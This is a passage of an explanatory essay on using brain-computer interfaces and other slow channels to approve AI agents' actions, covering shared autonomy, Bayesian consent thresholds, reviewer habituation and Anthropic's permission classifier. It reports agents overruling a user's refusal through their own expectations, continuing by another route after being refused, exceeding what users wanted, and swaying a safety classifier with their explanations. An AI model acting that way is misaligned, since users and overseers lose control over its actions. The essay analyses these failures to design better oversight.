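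The assistant can also offer its guesses as a short menu. Spelling "pay from the savings account" at ten characters a minute takes nearly three minutes, while choosing it from four options takes one selection. That selection carries at most two bits, so the assistant has supplied the rest of the instruction. The menu needs a "none of these" option, or the woman will have to pick something she doesn't want.

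For continuous movement, the system can blend the person's command with the AI's own plan. Researchers call this sharing of control **shared autonomy**. Farhadi and colleagues give the usual formula:

final command = (1 − α) × human command + α × AI command

The weight α runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the AI does). Some systems raise it as the AI becomes more confident about the goal. Suppose α is 0.8, and the AI commands full speed right (+1) while the woman steers full speed left (−1). The arm moves right at 60% of full speed, because 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. If she sends a command of zero to stop it, it still moves right at 80% of full speed. An interrupt therefore has to bypass the formula and cut off the AI's command too.

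Blending also affects what a system does by default when the operator sends no signal. In Zhu and colleagues' design, each firefighting robot heads for the largest fire it can see and keeps going if the operator sends nothing.

In a simpler division of work, the AI handles the movement but waits for the person's approval before each step. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* tested this with seven able-bodied men whose right arms were strapped into a motorised frame. Cameras guided the frame through a drinking task, and a signal from the wearer's brain (EEG) or eye movements started each step, such as reaching for, grasping or releasing the cup. Wearers started three quarters of the steps within 1.9 seconds with eye movements and within 4.1 seconds with EEG.

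### The UCLA copilot

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a demonstration of AI assistance. Four people wore EEG caps, and a decoder turned their brain signals into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. Three had no motor impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. In one task, participants had to move the cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they had to use the arm to move four blocks to designated positions.

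The AI used a camera to help guide the movements. According to the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, it used context such as video of the robot arm, the dynamics of the task, the history of the user's control and information from the decoder. It did not track the participants' eyes.

All four people completed both tasks significantly faster with the AI's help. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with it and could not finish without it. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that his cursor performance was 3.9 times as high with the AI, and the other three participants' performance was 2.1 times as high.

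The evidence is still thin. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept that included only one patient and used tasks that did not simulate daily life. That patient's paralysis affected his legs, so the result may not apply to someone who cannot move their arms.

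The gain is also unlikely to carry over to approvals. Moving a block takes a few choices (which block, and where to put it) and then a long series of small corrections. The copilot can take over many of these corrections once it can predict the goal well. A yes or no involves almost no movement to correct, so a copilot could only help with the choice itself.

Replacing the EEG with random noise would show how much of the success rate comes from the user. With eight targets, a copilot that completed every movement would reach the right one about one time in eight, so frequent success would be good evidence that the person had chosen. On a screen with only "yes" and "no", the same copilot would be right half the time and always appear to give a clear answer.

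### Choosing an object by gaze and an action by imagination

Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) gave the AI more of the work in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*. Eighteen healthy adults sat beside a robot arm, wearing an EEG cap and a headset that added labels to their view of the room. To select an object, they looked at it for three seconds. The label "Place" then appeared to the left of their gaze and "Use" to the right. They chose "Place" by imagining pushing something away with the left arm, or "Use" by imagining pulling something towards them with the right hand.

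The decoder had only two outputs, but it could control several kitchen tasks because the same imagined pull could mean drinking from a mug or opening a drawer, depending on the object. An AI model used camera images to generate the robot's movements for each task. The researchers had adapted the model with about 90 minutes of demonstrations covering nine tasks.

| Task | Commands needed | Time the robot spent on the actions | Total time |
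|---|---|---|---|
| Drink from a mug, then put it in a rack | 2 | 39 s | 112 s |
| Open a drawer, put a spoon in, close it | 3 | 45 s | 132 s |
| Open an oven, put a plate in, close it | 3 | 46 s | 116 s |

The robot failed only twice, both times while putting the mug away. Its movements took well under half of the total time. The rest, between 23 and 37 seconds per command, included selecting, decoding, correcting mistakes and resetting the arm.

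The brain signal was the weakest part. On the calibration recordings, the decoder told the two imagined movements apart with an average accuracy of 70%, with individual results from 60% to 94%. Accuracy rose to 86% in live use, which Zhang and colleagues credit to a rule that required three identical results in a row and to the option to correct a wrong result by looking away. The 86% therefore reflects brain and eye input together. They acknowledge that eye tracking alone could have handled every input, but argue that using two channels spreads the effort. The study didn't test gaze alone, so it doesn't show whether the EEG helped.

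Looking away while the decoder was still working cancelled the selection. Once the decoder had decided, the headset showed the command for five seconds, and looking away during that time made the robot perform the opposite action. This corrects a decoding error if the person wants one of the two actions. But if she wants neither, perhaps because a child has just reached for the mug, a glance at the child starts the other action instead of stopping the robot.

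The same rule would be dangerous in a payment agent. If the screen showed "hold" and the woman glanced at the door, the agent would pay. Looking away should always lead to a hold.

Other systems combine the same parts. *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* (2025) reports 93.1% accuracy in motor-imagery training and a rate of 14.8 bits per minute. The robot works out the grasp from camera images, though Zhang and colleagues point out that it handled only cubes. Wessling's *BrainCo demonstrates brain-controlled robot AI platform* (2026) describes the company's demonstration at a conference in July 2026, in which a person wearing an EEG headset thought about grabbing a cap and a robot arm grabbed it. A successful demonstration doesn't show how often the arm would move when nobody wanted it to.

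### How an expected yes overrules a no

Bayes' rule shows how an assistant's expectations can change an answer. It multiplies the odds before a reading by the strength of the new evidence:

odds of yes after the reading = odds of yes before × (chance of this reading if she means yes / chance of this reading if she means no)

Suppose the decoder is right 90% of the time and the assistant starts with a 95% probability of yes, or odds of 19 to 1. A "no" reading divides the odds by nine, as in the sequential test described earlier, which leaves 19 to 9, or a 68% probability of yes. A second, independent "no" reduces the odds to 19 to 81, or 19%. An assistant that picks the more probable answer will therefore still choose yes after her first refusal.

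| Assistant's expectation of yes | Probability of yes after one "no" | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 68% | 19% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 92% | 55% | 12% |

If the assistant puts the chance of a yes at 99%, she has to refuse three times before it calculates that a no is more likely. The usual measure of performance doesn't show this. Suppose she wants to approve 950 of 1,000 payments, and the decoder reads each answer once.

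| | Decoder alone | Decoder plus the 95% expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted payments that go through | 855 | 950 |
| Wanted payments that stop | 95 | 0 |
| Unwanted payments that stop | 45 | 0 |
| Unwanted payments that go through | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Like the disconnected sensor in the earlier example, the system reaches its higher accuracy by approving everything, whatever she answers.

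The arithmetic is right if she really does approve 95% of payments, and most "no" readings are then decoder errors. But the agent shouldn't release a payment just because yes is more likely than no. At odds of 19 to 9, releasing it makes sense only if an unwanted payment is less than 2.1 times as bad as a wrong block. If the effort of dealing with a wrong block is worth five euros to her, as in the earlier example, the agent should hold any payment where a wrong release would cost her more than about 11 euros, including the plumber's 480 euros.

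Even if the agent weighs the costs, its expectation that she will agree can be wrong. The 95% is an average over all payments, so it can be too high for a forged invoice. If the agent prepared the transfer because it took the invoice for genuine, the same mistake makes it overestimate the chance that she will agree. Its expectation is then least reliable when she most needs to refuse. If the agent also records each overruled refusal as an approval, her history will show that she always says yes, and its expectation will rise further.

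### Reading the answer without the assistant's expectations

To keep the agent's expectations from biasing the result, the decoder should receive the sensor recording but not the proposal or the agent's confidence in it. Designers also need to train the decoder on equal numbers of yes and no answers. If 95% of the training examples are yes, the decoder can learn to favour yes even if it receives nothing from the agent.

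This makes most approvals slower. The sequential test described earlier has limits of 81 to 1 in either direction, and each reading is 90% accurate and takes three seconds.

| | Starts at even odds | Starts at 95% yes |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to approve | 7.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Average time to refuse | 7.3 s | 12.9 s |
| Refusals that the system reads as approvals | 1.2% | 11.1% |

Starting at 95% halves the time for an approval because a single "yes" reading is enough. But refusing takes longer, and in one refusal out of nine the payment goes through anyway. If she approves 95% of proposals, the neutral version takes about three seconds longer per answer on average, or one minute a day at 20 proposals, which is a short delay for an approval gate. Someone steering a robot arm can't wait that long for every small movement, so blending makes sense there if she has a separate way to stop the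 arm.

The assistant can still use context to decide what to ask, and to ask for more evidence when a payment looks unusual, because neither use turns a no into a yes.

*When Noticing Is Not a Command* (Nguyen and Mayer, 2026) proposes a similar separation for cleaning robots. A person may notice a spill without wanting a robot to clean it while guests are in the room. In this design, an AI first estimates from EEG whether the person considers the spill relevant. The robot then chimes softly or turns slightly towards the spill, and a second EEG reading is used to classify the person's reaction as confirm, veto or unsure. The robot cleans the spill only if the result is confirm.

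The default is sensible, but the confirmation is still an involuntary signal. The design also lets the social situation influence how the system reads her answer, which could let the assistant's expectations affect the reading again. Nguyen and Mayer have not yet tested the design. They propose a study in which a hidden experimenter controls the robot, to see how people respond to its cues before anyone builds the decoder.

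### Whose answer is it?

Even when the assistant reads a yes or no correctly, it may add things the person never said. Suppose the woman refuses the payment, and a language model writes to the plumber, "I won't pay because you never fixed the leak." She only said no, but the plumber will think the accusation is hers. Chen and colleagues describe a speller that uses a language model to correct errors and complete sentences. This saves a lot of effort, but it can also make it unclear which words are the user's.

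The obvious safeguard is to show her the full message and send it only after a second yes. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce plausible but false statements, so users have to watch constantly for mistakes, and correcting one may take several rounds over a slow channel. They propose that agents state how confident they are and ask when a signal is ambiguous. She would have to answer those questions over the same slow channel, so a short, plain message such as "I'm not paying this invoice yet" is often better because it gives her little to check.

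The controversy over facilitated communication suggests a way to test who wrote an answer. In this practice, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who appears to type messages. In the 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures and asked what was in them. The typed answers matched what the helper had seen. Many helpers believed they were not influencing the typing.

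Researchers could test an AI assistant in the same way. They could tell the woman that an invoice is forged and give the assistant strong evidence that it is genuine. If she refuses and the system reports a yes, the answer came from the assistant. In daily use, the agent's records should help to show where an answer came from by listing the decoder's reading separately from anything the assistant added. When she says yes in the example above, the assistant's expectation multiplies the odds by 19 and her own signal multiplies them by only nine, a difference that would be hidden if the log entry were just "approved by user".

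The system also has to verify who is answering. A decoder trained only to tell yes from no can't detect that the wrong person is wearing the headset, so a carer who tries it on might approve a payment by accident. Someone might also fake an answer, so the channel needs the same protection against fraud as any other way of authorising a payment. Brain signals differ enough between people that they could help to confirm identity, but the system would then have to store a sensitive pattern that, unlike a password, the user can't change. It may be better to verify the user once, when a carer fits the device, and lock the channel whenever the device comes off.

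### Who controls the recordings

An EEG recording contains more than the user's yes-or-no answer. It may also show that the user was drowsy or that a price surprised them. Several jurisdictions now regulate such data, but their rules protect different things.

Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, including measurements of the brain and of nerves in the rest of the body. The protection applies only if a company uses or intends to use the data to identify someone, so a decoder that reads yes-or-no answers without checking identity may fall outside it. California's amendment, in force since January 2025, has no such condition. It gives people the right to limit how businesses use their neural data, but excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. Connecticut's law, in force since July 2026, covers only data from the brain and spinal cord.

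The law can therefore protect the same answer differently depending on how she gives it. EEG counts as neural data in California and Connecticut. Muscle signals from a wristband may count in California but probably do not in Connecticut, and gaze data from an ordinary camera does not count in either state. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no separate category for neural data, though its stricter rules for health data cover many medical uses.

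Chile went further in 2021 by adding protection for brain activity to its constitution. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which made the EEG headset used in the virtual-cube experiment, to delete a former senator's brain data.

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, and it took effect that month. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it also covers other data, such as eye movements, that can reveal a person's mental state. It is not legally binding, so enforcement depends on national laws.

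Chen and colleagues recommend federated learning, in which each user's device trains the decoder locally and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so the raw recordings stay with the user. Deleting those recordings quickly makes it harder to investigate a payment that the user says she never approved. A reasonable compromise is to keep the few seconds around each answer on her device until the deadline for disputing the payment has passed.

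### Closer collaboration and a duty of loyalty

Chen and colleagues want agents to become active partners of people who use brain-computer interfaces instead of just processing their signals. They describe a speller whose language model designs new screens and sets of choices as the user's needs change. The strongest reason for having an active partner is that someone who can send only a few bits a minute cannot specify every detail of a bank transfer or a meal, and may not be able to use a computer at all without an assistant that fills in the rest. An assistant that did not guess would give that person less control over daily life.

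They accept that closer collaboration threatens autonomy, privacy and equal access, and call for human oversight and regulation. The assistant can guess freely while it prepares a proposal and still leave the decision to the woman, which reduces the tension between help and control.

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that the law should treat brain foundation models as fiduciaries. These models learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings and adapt to new people and tasks with little extra data. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act for the benefit of a person who has to trust them and cannot easily check their work. Users can't see how a brain foundation model interprets their signals, and it might respond to reactions they are not aware of. Bhattacharjee and colleagues believe privacy laws such as the GDPR may not be enough, because these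 laws focus on who gets the data and do little to prevent subtle manipulation.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. For a payment agent, loyalty would rule out listing a lender's offer first in return for payment. Care would require testing the decoder on the woman herself, especially since models trained mostly on other groups may decode her signals poorly. Confidentiality would stop the company from selling a record of which prices surprised her. The researchers suggest enforcing these duties partly through a "guardian model" built into the system, backed by legislation and outside oversight.

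A duty of loyalty addresses systems that serve someone else's interests, but it does less about an assistant that serves her and is wrong about what she wants. The assistant in the Bayes example wasn't serving anyone else, and it still ignored her refusal. A guardian model with the same expectations would make the same mistake, and one designed to protect her might block a purchase it rated as unwise. The duty of care would therefore have to cover the decoder's design, including a rule that the agent's confidence in its own proposal never counts as evidence of her consent.

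## The judgement behind the answer

A system that counts only the woman's own signal as consent can still pay a forged invoice, because she may approve it. Even if her channel always conveyed the answer she meant, she would have to notice that something was wrong with the invoice. How much a better channel would help her depends on how quickly and accurately she judges proposals.

### A time budget for one decision

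Before she produces a signal, she has to notice the question, read it, understand it and decide.

Psychologists have measured the simplest decisions most thoroughly. A healthy adult needs about a quarter of a second to notice an expected signal, decide and press a button. Cancelling a movement takes about as long, typically 0.2 to 0.25 seconds after the signal to stop. That figure comes from stop-signal experiments, in which people respond as fast as they can to one signal but have to hold back if a second one follows.

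Choosing an answer adds to these times. *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes a standard model in which response time grows with the number of bits in the task. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in choice-reaction experiments at about 5 bits per second. At that rate, choosing between two equally likely answers, which takes one bit, would add about 0.2 seconds.

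A payment takes longer to judge because the woman has to read the proposal. At four words a second, she needs five seconds to read 20 words, and more time to check the amount against the plumber's quote. Code takes even longer, because guidelines often recommend inspecting no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, a 50-line change takes seven and a half minutes.

| Step | Stopping a robot arm | Approving the plumber's payment |
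|---|---|---|
| Notice | About 0.25 s, including the decision | About 0.25 s |
| Read | Nothing to read | About 5 s |
| Understand and decide | Included above | About a second for a familiar bill, up to a minute if she looks for the quote |
| Signal and decode | About 2 s by gaze | About 2 s by gaze, 5–15 s by counting flashes |

The times for understanding and deciding are assumptions, because records of real reviews rarely show them separately. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. The median time from submission to review was 3.9 hours for the reviewers' earlier reviews and 13.5 hours for their later ones. Those figures include time the code spent in a queue, so they don't show how long anyone looked at it.

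### When a faster channel stops helping

If she handles one proposal at a time, the number of decisions she can make is

decisions per hour = 3,600 / (review time + channel time)

with both times in seconds.

| Review time | 10-second channel | 1-second channel | Instant channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 240 | 600 | 720 |
| 60 s | 51 | 59 | 60 |

When review takes five seconds, replacing a ten-second channel with a one-second one allows two and a half times as many decisions. When review takes a minute, the same change allows only 15% more. Once the channel takes less than a tenth of the review time, making it faster can add at most 10%. That threshold is half a second for a five-second review and six seconds for a one-minute review. Scalp electrodes that read the brain's response to a flickering target take two to five seconds per answer, which is already fast enough for the one-minute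 review.

She could use the spare seconds to improve accuracy instead. In the earlier example, an approval took 7.3 seconds rather than 3.7 when the system read her answer without using the assistant's expectations. If she also spends a minute reviewing each action, the slower reading lowers her rate from 56.5 approvals an hour to 53.5. That is a small reduction for preventing the assistant from overruling her.

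The formula would be too pessimistic if she could read the next invoice while answering the last question. But Zheng and Meister describe central mental processing as strictly serial, and say that people are delayed in performing the second of two competing tasks. She therefore probably can't check an amount while counting flashes.

Interrupts are different because the signal takes longer than the judgement. A person can see within a fraction of a second that a robot arm is about to hit a cup, so halving a two-second gaze signal nearly halves the distance the arm travels before the interrupt registers.

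### Rare mistakes are easy to miss

A competent agent is usually right, which makes its mistakes harder to spot. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a suitcase. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect with letters, road hazards and medical images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among professionals as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

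People may miss rare targets for several reasons. They may demand stronger evidence before reporting something rare, the kind of criterion shift that Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another explanation, that answering "absent" becomes a motor habit and people do it before they finish searching. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of the images and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

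If habit were the main cause, a slow channel might protect the woman by giving her time to reconsider, but forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them detect rare targets when Wolfe and colleagues later tried it. They also tried six other remedies, including having two people search together. Only bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer increased detection, and these also increased false alarms.

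An agent could imitate that remedy by planting a few fake bad proposals and telling her afterwards whether she caught them. Planting targets has had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents it as a way to reduce misses, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. The miss rates also don't transfer directly to payments, because a payee's name in large print is easier to find than a weapon in a crowded suitcase, though one changed digit in a long account number is a closer match.

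Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed markedly more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Relying on a machine adds another source of error, **automation bias**, which is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and that they give repeated warnings less attention over time, an effect called habituation. The man with his hands in the dough is exposed to both effects, since he is busy and may have said yes to the last thirty questions.

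### What people do at a permission prompt

Coding agents provide the largest test of human approval so far. Users answer a permission prompt with a click or a key press. This channel is nearly perfect, so any bad answers come from the user's judgement.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

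Measuring a user's judgement requires knowing which commands are bad, because approval rates alone can't measure it. If 97% of the commands are safe, a user who approves 97% of them may be exactly right rather than careless. A user who rejects more plans isn't necessarily reading them better, since she may reject a harmless plan because she wants something different.

Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An AI classifier, which judged the same commands without seeing the testers' answers, blocked 937 (89%). About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of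 those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that a prompt alone offers little protection, though the exact rate may not apply elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so people guarding their own money might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify a product change.

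A better channel can add little when the user's judgement fails. If an agent makes 100 bad proposals and the user refuses only a few, a channel that transmits all of the refusals will block few more proposals than one that transmits 75% of them.

| Share of bad proposals she recognises | Stopped with a 75% hit rate | Stopped with a perfect channel |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 100 |
| 70% | 52–53 | 70 |
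| 13.6% | 10 | 14 |

Making the channel perfect stops 25 more bad proposals if she recognises them all, but only three or four more if she is as inattentive as the testers. Raising the share she recognises from 13.6% to 70% stops about 42 more, even with the imperfect channel.

Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people over seven months. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Their average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

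Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly and acknowledge that the agents may have improved. They argue that people with good reason to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code as thoroughly. But the number of comments depends on how many faults a reviewer finds as well as how closely she looks, so better code would also attract fewer comments.

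Users' own accounts suggest other reasons for saying yes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Prompts can also leave out information that users need to judge a request. Of the 290 incident reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Similarly, a user asked "Pay the plumber?" can't tell from the prompt whether the invoice is from last year.

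### What developers changed

Many users had already stopped answering at least some permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic responded by moving most approvals from the user to the classifier. It introduced this "auto mode" as a preview in March 2026, made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August, and announced in October that the change would spread to most of its Claude apps. The software can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. The classifier judges riskier actions, and if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

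The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier performed worse in a test that included both the explanations and the output of the agent's tools. A person at an approval gate usually sees the explanation. When the agent tells the woman that the plumber came on Tuesday and the price matches the quote, it gives her a reason not to check either claim.

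Replacing her judgement also has drawbacks. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes actions themselves.

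In the testers' experiment, keeping human review alongside the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of them. Together they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. The benefit should be larger when the person has information the classifier lacks, such as whether the plumber came.

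Other products reduce the number of prompts by approving whole plans or confining the agent to a restricted environment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" rules reduce fatigue by quietly widening what the agent may do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users more often approved actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They had in effect replaced approving actions in advance with interrupting them, which works only if users notice a problem in time to stop it.

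A refusal may also fail after the system has received it correctly. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a practitioner who refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and was unsure whether it still respected the limit. If the woman refuses a bank transfer and the agent pays by card instead, the channel has conveyed her no correctly, but the agent has ignored her decision.

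### More actions than anyone can judge

How much judgement a user must exercise depends on how often the agent acts. If the agent makes 20 proposals a day and the woman reviews each for a minute, she spends about 20 minutes a day on decisions with a channel that takes one second per answer, and about 23 minutes with one that takes ten seconds. She could manage the longer time, though it may tire her.

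In software work, Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and many run several agents at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when necessary.

Four agents that each take an action every ten seconds would together take 1,440 actions an hour. With an instant channel, one person could judge half of them at five seconds each, or one in 24 at a minute each. If a company ran 30,000 such agents, they would take 10.8 million actions an hour. Approving each one would require 15,000 people at five seconds an action, or 180,000 at a minute, all working without a break. A better channel would not reduce these numbers, because they already assume that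 answering takes no time. People can oversee this many agents only if most actions are not sent to them for approval.

### Is slow human output a safety problem?

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has long argued that people need a faster connection to computers, partly because of AI. ITPro's *Elon Musk* reports that he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that a high-bandwidth interface to the brain would help achieve symbiosis between humans and machines and "maybe solves the control problem". He meant output in particular, or how fast a person can send information to a machine.

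Musk gave a fuller version in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, recorded in 2024. He said that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. For an AI system that could communicate at trillions of bits per second, talking to a human would be like talking to a tree. It is hard to learn what would make a plant happy because plants communicate so little, and an AI system would have the same trouble with us. Musk concluded that increasing human output a thousandfold or even a millionfold would help align AI with what people collectively want. He said the idea may help with AI safety but is not a sure thing.

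His estimate of the daily average is reasonable. At 16,000 spoken words a day, five letters per word and one bit per letter, the average is 0.93 bits per second. The question is what a faster rate would improve.

A faster channel would barely shorten approvals. A yes or no is a single bit, which takes a tenth of a second to send at 10 bits per second. If the person reviews the action for a minute first, sending the answer takes about a six-hundredth of the total time. Musk suggested that Neuralink might reach a million bits per second within five years, but even that would save less than a tenth of a second per approval.

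Instructions support his argument better. Spelling "pay from the savings account" took nearly three minutes in the earlier example, far longer than the woman needs to decide. Card and colleagues' participant reached 56 words a minute with his speech implant, and at that speed the same instruction would take about five seconds. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured a similar gap for pointing, with a mouse carrying about 5 to 6 bits per second and a hands-free headband less than 0.5. People with severe paralysis therefore have a bandwidth problem, and solving it would let them correct an agent instead of only refusing. Most of that gain comes from reaching the speed of ordinary speech, not from exceeding it a thousandfold.

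Musk's broader point is about what AI systems know of human wishes. These systems can learn from what people have written and from earlier decisions, as well as from live output. More output also might not contain more considered wishes. Musk himself remarked that slow communication forces people to pick out what matters, and that they would probably become more verbose at higher speeds.

A slow human still creates a safety problem, because the delay gives companies a reason to remove the approval step. An agent that could act every ten seconds loses six actions while the woman spends a minute reviewing a proposal. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code submissions. A faster output channel would do little to reduce the incentive to remove approval, because most of the delay comes from reading and judging.

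### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion, a conclusion that undermines Musk's plan. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

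To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that the hands and mouth do not set the limit. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about the same 10 bits per second and could just as well use a telephone. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees that engineering may not be able to bypass this limit.

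The number depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds and about 13 measured by its words. These differences hardly matter compared with the millionfold increase that Musk hopes for.

A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out much of what the nervous system does. The New York Times (2024) reports that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei would include the unconscious signals that control movement, although he finds the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Angle, writing for the brain-implant company Paradromics, estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that maintaining posture alone takes about 465 bits per second.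 Those signals matter for moving a prosthetic leg, but approving a payment is a conscious task.

Nobody has ruled out a faster stream of thought that the body can't express. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and calls the size of any hidden stream an empirical question. But he argues that even if an implant could read more of the brain, the user would still have to select, recognise and authorise a decoded state before it counted as her expression. An implant might detect several possible answers while she is still making up her mind, but detecting them earlier would not speed up her decision.

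The 10-bit estimate also describes practised people doing familiar tasks, so it can't be used to predict how fast someone can judge an invoice. A reviewer who takes a minute to give a one-bit answer delivers about 0.017 bits per second, roughly 1/600 of the supposed limit. She spends that minute taking in information and comparing it with what she knows, so speeding up input is a more promising way to save time than speeding up her answer. According to *Leverage Laws* (2026), a person can tell an agent at most about 20 bits per second, the rate it gives for speech, but there is much more room for improvement in how agents present information to people.

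If a clearer display cut her review from 60 seconds to 30 without making her less careful, she could make 116 decisions an hour with a one-second channel instead of 59. Keeping the 60-second review and making the channel instant would raise the number only to 60. The display could put the invoice next to the original quote and highlight any difference in the payee or the amount. It should show the documents themselves, because a summary written by the agent would repeat the agent's mistakes, even though it would save more time.

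## Turning an uncertain signal into a permission

A clear display helps the woman judge the invoice, but the gate still has to act on a decoder's output that may be wrong. The designer decides in advance how much evidence the gate requires, what it does when there is too little, and which other signals it waits for.

### How much evidence a yes needs

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Releasing a payment has the lower expected cost if

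probability that she means yes > loss / (loss + cost of a wrong hold)

The loss is what an unwanted payment would cost her. If a wrong hold costs five euros' worth of effort, as in the earlier examples, the threshold for the plumber's invoice is 480/485, or 99.0%. In the sequential test described earlier, two matching answers gave 98.8% and three gave 99.9%, so the gate should ask a third time, which takes another three seconds.

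For a three-euro bus ticket, the formula gives a threshold of 3/8, or 37.5%. The gate could then buy the ticket even when the evidence favoured a no. To follow her answer, the gate needs a threshold that stays above 50%, however cheap the purchase.

When the evidence supports neither answer, the decoder can abstain. This reduces errors, but she has to answer more often. In a veto window, an abstention lets the payment go through unless the gate treats an unclear signal differently from silence. Suppose that out of 100 refusals, the decoder reads 80 clearly, finds 15 unclear and misses five. If unclear signals count as silence, 20 unwanted payments go out. If the gate instead stops the countdown and asks again, the only unwanted payments are from the five missed refusals and any of the 15 that the decoder misses the second time. But she also has to answer an extra question whenever a cough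 or a stray glance produces an unclear signal.

These rules work only if the decoder's confidence is accurate. If a decoder assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time, one in five answers that pass the plumber threshold will be wrong.

### GUARDIAN: checking the signal before acting

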